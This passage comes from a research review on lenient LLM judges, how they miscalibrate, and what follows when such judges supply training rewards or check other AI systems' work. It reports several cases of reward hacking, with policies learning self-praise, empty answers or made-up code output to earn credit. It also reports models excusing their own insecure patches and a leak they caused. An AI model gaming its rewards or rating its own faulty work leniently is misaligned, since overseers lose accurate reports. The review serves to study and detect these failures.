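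This is good evidence about particular biases, but not about leniency. The researchers studied seven kinds of surface cue, and the three they used in these interventions all lowered scores. The strict prompt lowered the average score by three points without removing the cues' effects, which suggests that a judge's general generosity is at least partly separate from those effects. To study leniency in the same way, researchers would need to compare the judge's activations on work it overrates with its activations on similar work it scores as experts do.

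Mukherjee and Sitaram searched judges' activations for information missing from the judges' verdicts. They trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts the human choice from those activations. On the LLMBar pairs, the probe was right 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.6 per cent for the verdicts. Some of that gain came from surface features such as length. After the researchers removed the influence of nine such features, the probe was right 68.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent when they shuffled the human labels.

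The activations therefore contained some useful information that the verdicts didn't reflect. But probes gave no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, which is the usual way to measure leniency. A successful probe also doesn't show that the judge could have used the information. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found signals of reasoning errors in models' activations, but four attempts to correct the reasoning with those signals failed.

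### Inability or unwillingness?

In scoring, judges without a reference answer accept wrong answers because they miss the faults, especially when they would make the same mistake. The scale and prompt better explain scores that are too high by a steady amount, because changing the instructions can shift every score for the same work. Human rating habits may explain why judges leave the lowest categories unused when there is no objective standard. Fluent writing probably raises scores a little further.

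Models give users warmer feedback on the same poem or argument when the user likes it. Missed faults and vague scales can't explain this, because the text hasn't changed. In Li, Menon and colleagues' Reddit study, models also dropped some of their criticisms when the story was the user's own. Wang and colleagues, cited in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), found more sycophancy when a claim was in the first person than in the third. Preference training fits these results best, but people also soften criticism when they speak to an author, so a model could have learned some of this from human writing before any preference training.

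Researchers could separate these causes by planting known errors in essays and giving the same model four requests, each in a new chat. "Unwillingness" here means only that the model reports a fault in one situation and omits it in another.

| Request | Can't recognise the error | Overlooks it unless directed | Unwilling to criticise the user | Doesn't turn faults into lower marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
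| "Is there an error in this sentence?" | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| "A stranger wrote this. List the errors." | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| "I wrote this. List the errors." | Misses it | Misses it | Leaves it out | Finds it |
| "A stranger wrote this. Mark it out of 100." | Too high | Too high | Fair | Too high |

The experiment would also need copies of the essays without the planted errors, because a model that reports an error in every sentence would otherwise seem very good at finding them. Experts would have to mark both versions to show how many marks a grader should deduct for each error.

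Villuri and colleagues' method could then show whether a model misses errors because of its cut-off. If the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separate faulty sentences from sound ones, a different cut-off would catch many of the errors. If neither the scores nor a probe can separate them, the model probably can't detect the error. Villuri and colleagues found this second pattern when their model had to follow a long series of moves on a grid.

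Running the four requests on the same model before and after preference training would test whether that training causes any unwillingness. If the model leaves out more of the user's errors after training but still finds them in a stranger's essay, the training is the likely cause.

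## What happens when a lenient judge supplies the reward for training another model?

A judge that accepts wrong answers at random usually slows training without misdirecting it. But if the wrong answers it accepts share a feature, such as a confident tone, the model in training can learn to produce that feature instead of better answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the kind of error a judge makes matters more than how often it errs.

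### From verdicts to reward

A common training method is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The policy, which is the model in training, writes several responses to the same prompt. The judge gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

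Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Only the comparison matters, so a judge that adds the same amount to every score does no harm. Random leniency in yes-or-no verdicts works in a similar way. A right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns 1 − TNR. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

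average reward = (1 − TNR) + J × c, where J = TPR + TNR − 1

The term 1 − TNR, the share of wrong answers passed, is the same for every response, so subtracting the group's average removes it:

average reward − group's average = J × (c − share of right answers in the group)

Random errors by the judge multiply the learning signal by Youden's J, which is the true positive rate (TPR) plus the true negative rate (TNR) minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 passes three-quarters of the wrong answers and has a J of 0.21. If half of the responses are right, a right one receives an expected reward 0.105 above the group's average, compared with 0.5 under a perfect judge. Right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, so the policy should improve.

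GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which depends on how many responses the judge passes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is therefore J divided by that standard deviation. The table uses this formula to compare the signals from the lenient judge, a perfect judge, and a harsh judge with the lenient judge's two rates swapped.

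| Right answers in the group | Signal from the lenient judge | Signal from the harsh judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% of a perfect judge's | 21% of a perfect judge's |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% |

Both judges have the same J, but the lenient one's rewards are less useful for training on hard problems, where most answers are wrong. It passes so many wrong answers that a reward is weak evidence that an answer is right.

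### When errors are random

Rad and colleagues predict that a policy will improve whenever J is above zero, drift without learning when J is zero, and get worse when J is negative. They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They used software tests to determine which programs were right, then changed some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of the test problems before training.

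| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

At a J of 0.3, the model learned less from the lenient verdicts than from the harsh ones. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formula for the last stage of training, but their formula for the signal explains it better. By the signal formula, harsh verdicts give more than twice as much signal as lenient ones on a problem that the model solves 12.8 per cent of the time. The formula for the last stage favours the lenient judge.

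The theory also predicts that every policy trained with a positive J will eventually become as accurate as one trained by a perfect judge, but these runs were too short to test that. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles at a lower accuracy when J is lower, however long it trains.

Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2, about the same as the lenient judge's. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on only 30 per cent of the questions, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

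J can also fall during training. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. If the lenient judge's TNR fell from 0.25 to below 0.04 as the policy improved, J would become negative and training would start to reward wrong answers more than right ones. Gupta and Joshi caution that no one has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

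### When the policy can trigger the error

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard problem. One is right, one is wrong but has a feature that leads the judge to accept it, and the judge correctly rejects the other six. The group's average reward is 0.25, and the two accepted responses are each 0.75 above it, so training reinforces the feature as much as the right answer. If the feature is easier to produce, it can spread until nearly every response has it. The rewards are then all equal, and the policy stops learning.

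Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems with exact answers. They trained two small models with a program that checked the models' answers, and built a different fault into the program for each run. Because they also kept the true answers, they could see whether the models were really improving.

In two of the runs, the faulty program accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was a polite opening, the model put it at the start of its responses and mostly did the arithmetic properly, but its accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was associated with programming, the model began writing code-like text and making up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for the polite word and 0.6 per cent for the programming word, compared with 85.6 per cent for a model trained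 without the fault.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure called *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that an accurate checker would give to responses containing a feature. If it is positive, the feature tends to come with right answers, and rewarding it usually leads to a plateau. If it is negative and the feature is already common, rewarding it can destroy the model's ability to do the task. Rare features with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training and do no harm.

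The grading program's error rate at the start of training did not reliably predict how good the trained model would be. When one faulty program accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, the model's accuracy levelled off. The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. The stricter program accepted fewer wrong answers at first but produced a worse model, probably because it rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

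Wrongly rejecting answers did less damage than wrongly accepting them, even when the program rejected every response in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, because they still needed right answers to earn a reward.

Gupta and Joshi report similar failures with real LLM judges. One judge tended to accept responses that only announced that reasoning was about to begin, and 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became announcements of this kind. With another judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers.

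Consistent leniency doesn't always have this effect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete programming tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The leniency came from the tests for particular problems, and the policy didn't learn to exploit it. The table summarises the survey's findings.

| What the error depends on | Can the policy learn to trigger it? | Usual result |
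|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy |
| The problem, such as weak tests or a wrong answer key | Usually not | Little effect or a gradual loss of accuracy |
| A feature of the response | Yes, if the policy already produces it often enough | Accuracy levels off or collapses |

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and Qwen models can behave unusually. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, although J was zero, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, and one explanation is that Qwen had seen the test in its original training. A rising test score is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the judge's rewards.

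### Rubric rewards in medicine and science

Answers to medical questions can't usually be checked with a program, so developers often have an LLM judge apply a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what a policy learns from such a judge. Each prompt had its own list of weighted criteria, and the reward was:

reward = total weight of the criteria that the judge credits ÷ total weight of all the criteria

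The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in one run, and GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, supplied them in the other. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but played no part in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

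| Judge | Subject | Verdicts too generous before training | Verdicts too harsh before training | Wrong credits among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

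Mahmoud and colleagues call their error figures rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, since they and the share that matched the panel's verdicts add up to 100 per cent. The untrained model met about 29 per cent of the medical rubrics by weight. If the same proportion of criteria was met, GPT-4o-mini would have credited about 15 per cent of unmet criteria and rejected about 23 per cent of met ones, for a J of roughly 0.6. If these errors had been random, they should only have slowed learning.

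GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept rising after the policy trained on them had stopped improving. In the medical run, the panel's average score for that policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about halfway through, then fell slightly to 0.36. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's rewards reached 0.319 on HealthBench and finished at 0.316.

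Some of GPT-4o-mini's wrong credits had little to do with training. By the same rough estimate, nearly a third of its medical credits were already wrong before training, not far below the starting figure of 39 per cent. The later rise could also be partly because there were too few real improvements to credit. But the reward kept rising while the panel's score didn't, so the policy must have been learning to earn undeserved credit. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points.

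The panel can be wrong, but on a separate set of answers marked by experts, each member agreed with the experts about as well as human experts agree with each other on similar tasks. A bigger limitation is that Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each set-up, so chance differences between runs could affect the details.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to explain each of 53,447 wrong credits and a smaller model to sort the explanations. They found three main kinds. One of their criteria requires a medical answer to state that, in pregnancy, plasma volume increases more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood. These invented answers show how a judge could wrongly credit it:

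| Kind of error | Share of wrong credits | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Says that plasma increases more than red cells, but not that this dilutes the blood |
| The judge fills in something unstated | 34.6% | Says that the blood becomes more dilute, leaving the judge to infer why |
| The judge accepts something merely related | 29.4% | Says that pregnancy changes the blood in many ways |

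In each case the judge gives the answer the benefit of the doubt, even though the grading instructions explicitly required it to reject an answer that met only part of a criterion.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of a general weakness in rubric judging. That is plausible, though the same two models explained and sorted all the errors, which could have made the proportions look more alike than they were.

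### Why a better judge did not rescue an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained on rewards from GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent when comparing overall quality without them.

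| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding mistakes or other unwanted content. The policy's answers became nearly three times as long, and the number of incorrect claims rose. The policy met 42.5 per cent of the "include this" criteria after training, up from 27.6 per cent, while its score on the other criteria fell slightly. These figures are consistent with the rubrics rewarding length, but only an experiment with different weights could confirm that.

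The judges' preference for the untrained model may be somewhat exaggerated, because they were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which made it harder for the trained model to win. No human experts compared the answers. HealthBench scores rose during the same run, but that doesn't show which model is better, because about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards answers for including something. On HealthBench prompts, the judges rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall than the untrained one.

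The better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. A better judge fixes errors in applying the rubric, but the rubric itself must be improved to fix the remaining problem.

### Which flaws does a policy find?

A policy can only learn to exploit a flaw that it sometimes triggers by accident. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction that developers can make before training:

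exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the feature × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 2 per cent have a feature that fools the judge 60 per cent of the time, the judge wrongly rewards about 3.1 responses per step. If 0.5 per cent have another feature that fools it 90 per cent of the time, it wrongly rewards only about 1.2. The policy will probably exploit the more common feature first, even though the judge catches it more often.

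Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against seven judges on mathematics problems and looked for 14 kinds of non-answer, such as meaningless symbols or bare claims to be correct. The model learned to exploit at least one kind in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The kind with the highest false-positive rate, meaning the one that fooled the judge most often, came first in only six of those 12 runs. But the false-positive rate was nearly as good as exposure at separating the kinds that the model exploited from those that it didn't.

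A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. The six judges measured had a balanced accuracy between 0.93 and 0.99 on the policy's own answers, yet policies exploited several of them. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original model. A judge's overall leniency is therefore partly separate from how exploitable it is.

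The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems, which it originally solved about 17 per cent of the time. On these, an accepted non-answer is often compared with a group of failures, so it gets a large advantage, about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Random leniency also weakens the training signal most on hard problems, so developers have the most reason to check a judge there.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model were non-answers of these kinds, and it exploited none of the flaws in three control runs of 300 steps. So the researchers first trained the policy on examples that included non-answers, to make exploitation possible. The study is good evidence about which flaw a policy exploits first, but not about how often policies discover flaws on their own. Larger policies might also find flaws outside the 14 kinds.

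In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied subtler features in open-ended writing. They added 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular layout or self-praise. This let them separate the bonus from the ordinary score. A small Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting between training steps 68 and 478.

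The model tended to find a feature sooner if the feature appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones early in training. Self-praise had the weakest link with good responses in both datasets, and the model exploited it last, but it did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that features associated with bad answers do more harm, although it rests on only six runs.

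### Detecting exploitation during training

The training reward is a poor warning sign because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted.

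With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped rising, while the training reward kept rising. In all four main runs, the check and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the check measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete. With GPT-OSS-120B, the check kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained medical model when judging without the rubric.

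Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that compares responses from different stages of training and looks for habits that have become more common. They gave it the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the hidden bonus. The best version found exploitation in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three. Self-praise may look harmless in a single response but becomes suspicious when it spreads through later ones. Because all six runs contained exploitation, they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a policy that was simply getting better.

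## What does leniency do when AI systems check the work of AI systems?

A lenient AI checker lets faulty work through, and adding more checkers helps only if they catch different faults. Experiments show that judges miss more errors when a stronger model wrote the answer, and that models can rate their own work too generously when they check it in the same conversation. Nearly all the studies used test sets, so claims about how much harm leniency does in working systems are mostly inferences.

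*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes how coding agents use LLM judges. A judge may rank candidate patches (proposed changes to a program), choose tools, and decide whether to accept a patch or ask a person to review it. The agent can usually try again if the judge wrongly rejects a patch, but a wrongly accepted patch may never be checked again.

### How errors get through a chain of checks

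Suppose a coding agent writes 64 faulty patches, and each patch must pass one, two or three checks. The table shows how many faulty patches get through, depending on the judges' true negative rate (TNR) and on whether they miss the same faults.

| Number of checks | TNR 0.25, independent errors | TNR 0.75, independent errors | TNR 0.75, same faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | 16 |
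| 3 | 27 | 1 | 16 |

Jain and colleagues found a TNR close to 0.25 for LLMs checking feedback on students' code. Three independent checks with a TNR of 0.25 let through more faulty patches than a single check with a TNR of 0.75. Extra checks also reject more good work. If each check accepts 96 per cent of good patches, three independent checks together reject about 12 per cent.

Most pairs of judges probably fall between the last two columns. If two judges have the same TNR, and *r* is the correlation between their verdicts on faulty work, then:

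second judge's TNR on faults the first judge missed = TNR × (1 − r)

With a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two judges' errors, the second judge rejects only 37.5 per cent of the 16 remaining faulty patches. This leaves 10 faulty patches, instead of the 4 that would remain if the errors were independent.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each fault its own probability of getting past the judge. A fault that the judge accepts nearly every time will survive almost any number of checks. This applies whether the checks are repeated runs of one model or runs of related models that tend to miss the same faults.

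The calculation is mathematical, and only experiments can show how often real judges miss the same faults. *OSReward* found that the main failing of every judge family it tested was accepting unfinished computer tasks as successes. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. These results suggest that a second LLM check usually adds less than its TNR implies.

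### Approving code, tasks and research

LLM judges can be very accurate when the right verdict is clear. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 judge designs classified answers with an average accuracy of 96.5 per cent, and even the worst reached 92.7 per cent. The leniency rate, however, was 81.3 per cent with a basic prompt and 52.4 per cent with a long, detailed one. Two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5 per cent of ambiguous items, so the choice of judge matters most for borderline work.

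Code can look better than it is, because some faults appear only when the program runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a real codebase that a judge scored 4 out of 5 and a human expert scored 2, and argues that judges give too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments. It also describes a judge that was too harsh, failing an agent's contract review for not mentioning a punctuation error even though the agent had correctly identified a three-year commercial lock-in as the main problem. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often judges make such mistakes.

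Zhao and colleagues found that irrelevant text in the prompt can also change a judge's verdict on code. When a GPT-based judge had to choose the better of two sets of software tests, irrelevant text lowered its accuracy from 77.5 to 62.5 per cent. This is evidence of unreliability rather than leniency, because the judge could not approve both sets.

Some judges of agents' work are strict rather than lenient. In *OSReward*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku belonged to a small, stricter group that caught more failed tasks but also rejected more successful ones. The best judges balanced the two kinds of error, but they were few.

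AI-written research is harder to check than a finished computer task, because a reviewer who reads only the paper can't tell whether the experiments took place. In Baumann and colleagues' test, AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after they were rewritten, and at least one rewrite contained a made-up experiment. A second reviewer with only the paper would probably have the same problem, but the test didn't measure how often AI reviewers accept invented results.

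### Checking a more capable model

Zhou and colleagues found that one judge correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematical solutions but 17% of a stronger model's. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites these rates when it discusses training, but they come from two different models, not from one model that improved during training.

The fall isn't simply due to stronger models making their mistakes on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues calculated the TNR only on problems that every model got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per problem from each model. They also had GPT-4.1-mini look for obvious faults, such as contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing final answers. It found fewer of these in the stronger models' wrong answers, though it could have missed subtle ones.

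A stronger model can therefore make fewer mistakes without fewer of them getting through. Suppose a weak model gets 50 per cent of its answers wrong and a strong one gets 20 per cent wrong, and the judge's TNR is 0.68 for the first and 0.17 for the second:

weak model: 0.50 × (1 − 0.68) = 16.0 per cent of all answers are undetected errors

strong model: 0.20 × (1 − 0.17) = 16.6 per cent of all answers are undetected errors

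The error rates are invented, but the example shows how a falling TNR can cancel out the benefit of a better model.

A better judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem of leniency. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter other models' answers, keeping only the answers each judge accepted. GPT-4o's advantage over the smaller judge shrank as the models being checked became stronger. When those models were strong, filtering raised the share of right answers by at most 10 percentage points.

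This is direct evidence about fifteen models from 2024 and 2025, on problems with known answers. The claim that today's judges will miss most of the errors of more capable models is an inference. Judges are improving too, and Zhou and colleagues found that models better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends testing a judge on errors from the model it will check, because artificial errors or another model's errors may be easier to catch.

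### Comparing judges with each other or with experts

If the other judges are all lenient, an accurate one can look harsh. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, a February 2026 study of merchant risk, found an example. Five models each described five levels of risk for businesses that take card payments, with examples such as grocery shops and betting companies. Each model then scored all five texts ten times. Twenty-six payment-industry experts scored the same texts without knowing which model had written them.

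| Author of the text | Its own score | Average from the other four judges | Average from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.08 | 9.39 | 8.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | 8.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | 8.20 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 8.05 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | 7.73 |

GPT-5.1 scored its own text almost exactly as the experts did. It looked harsh only because the other judges' average was 0.33 points higher. Claude also looked harsh next to the other judges, but it scored its own text 0.20 points above the experts' score.

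The judges scored the texts higher than the experts did in 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and text, and the average gap over all 25 was 0.46 points. The other judges' averages still put the texts in the same order as the experts did. But with a pass mark of 8.4, four texts would pass on the five judges' average scores and only two on the experts'.

The evidence is direct, but it covers only five texts. The experts' scores for each text had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 0.9, so the average gap of 0.46 is smaller than the usual difference between two experts. Averaging the scores of 26 experts makes the gap more reliable for these texts, but the gap could be quite different for other work.

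### Models grading their own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model rates the same work differently depending on where it appears in the conversation, an effect related to the self-preference that Gemini and Grok seemed to show.

Models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Software tests showed which patches worked. In the baseline, the model saw the patch in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the other versions, the model rated the patch either in the same reply that contained it or in its next reply.

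When GPT-5 rated patches in a new conversation, it gave the working patch the higher rating in 99 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of one working and one faulty patch. This fell to 92 per cent when it rated its own patch in the next reply and 89 per cent in the same reply. The ratings rose mainly for faulty patches, so the model had become more lenient towards its errors.

The effect also appeared in judgements about safety. In one test, the models had followed harmful instructions hidden in a program's comments and written insecure patches. In one set-up, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own earlier work. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Judgements also sometimes became more severe, but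 this was five to ten times rarer.

Simply telling a model that it had written a patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. Similarly, hiding the authors' names in the merchant-risk study reduced the judges' average leniency only from 0.46 to 0.43. Letting models reason more didn't consistently help either.

Developers could easily miss this problem in testing, because a test that uses another model's work can make self-checking look safer than it is. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, it still separated working patches from faulty ones 99 per cent of the time. Khullar and colleagues used fairly short, simple tasks, so applying their findings to sessions where an agent writes and checks code for hours is an inference.

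### When the judge knows what a bad grade will lead to

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when they are told the consequences of their verdicts. Three open models labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. Some prompts mentioned no consequences, while others included a notice that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

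The largest drop on the HarmBench test set was for responses written to be subtly harmful. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1 per cent of them unsafe without a notice and 23.3 per cent with the notice about millions of users, although one might expect that notice to make a judge more careful. Gupta, Nair and colleagues searched the model's written reasoning for words about retraining, withdrawal and deployment and found none, so someone reading it would have had no sign that the notice had affected the verdict.

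The effect is weaker overall than in this case. On HarmBench, the notices lowered the share of responses labelled unsafe in 30 of 36 comparisons. On WildGuard, another set of safety tests, they lowered it in 15 comparisons, raised it in 13 and left it unchanged in 8. The published averages across both sets show drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and notice, but the detailed results imply an average drop of only about 1.5 points. Part of this drop was an improvement, because the judges also labelled fewer safe responses as unsafe.

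The experiment also lacked a notice of similar length that mentioned no consequences, so the judges may have reacted to the extra text rather than to the consequences. All three notices tended to lower the share labelled unsafe, whether they mentioned a punishment or a reward, which makes the extra text a more plausible explanation. Rilke and Sliwka found almost no effect when they told GPT-5-mini that its rating would determine a worker's bonus. Whether stated consequences generally make judges lenient is therefore uncertain, and Gupta, Nair and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models.

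### Agents that check less when they work in teams

Faulty work can also get through because nobody checks it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

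With some models, teams of agents built much less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, so stronger models didn't always have larger gaps.

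On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the program. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught on average 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs did. The difference fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The link between these behaviours and the gap in results was weaker for the news recommender, where they consistently explained part of the gap with only one model.

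This differs from leniency, because a lenient judge examines faulty work and approves it, whereas these agents often never examined the whole program or left a known problem for someone else. A simple formula separates the steps:

share of faults fixed = share examined × TNR × share of detected faults that someone fixes

In an invented example, a team examines half of the faults, detects 80 per cent of those and fixes half of what it detects, so it fixes 20 per cent of all the faults. A judge with a TNR of 1 would raise that only to 25 per cent. A stricter judge is therefore not enough when the main problem is that many faults are never examined or fixed.

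Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable change was to have the manager write the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to edit any part of it.

The evidence for a difference between teams and single agents is direct, because the researchers ran the same task both ways about 30 times per model. The explanation is less certain, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew how each program had performed when it read the agents' records to decide whether they had tested the program and found harm. It had to quote evidence for each finding, but knowing the result could still have influenced what it looked for.

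## What reduces leniency, and at what cost?

Giving a judge a correct reference answer is the best-supported way to make it less lenient on questions with one right answer. Harsh instructions and detailed prompts mostly replace wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, and extra judges add little because they tend to miss the same faults. A formula can correct an overall pass rate without changing the judge, but it requires work marked by experts and gives very uncertain results when the judge is poor.

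A judge can become less lenient without getting better at telling good work from bad. A remedy improves that ability only if it raises Youden's J. The judge that accepts 96 per cent of good work and rejects 25 per cent of bad work has a J of 0.21. If it also rejected a random 30 per cent of the work it now accepts, it would reject 47.5 per cent of bad work but accept only 67.2 per cent of good work, and J would fall to 0.15.

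Correcting the pass rate or average after grading does not change the individual verdicts. It helps someone comparing two systems, but not a student who wants to know whether one essay is good enough.

### Reference answers

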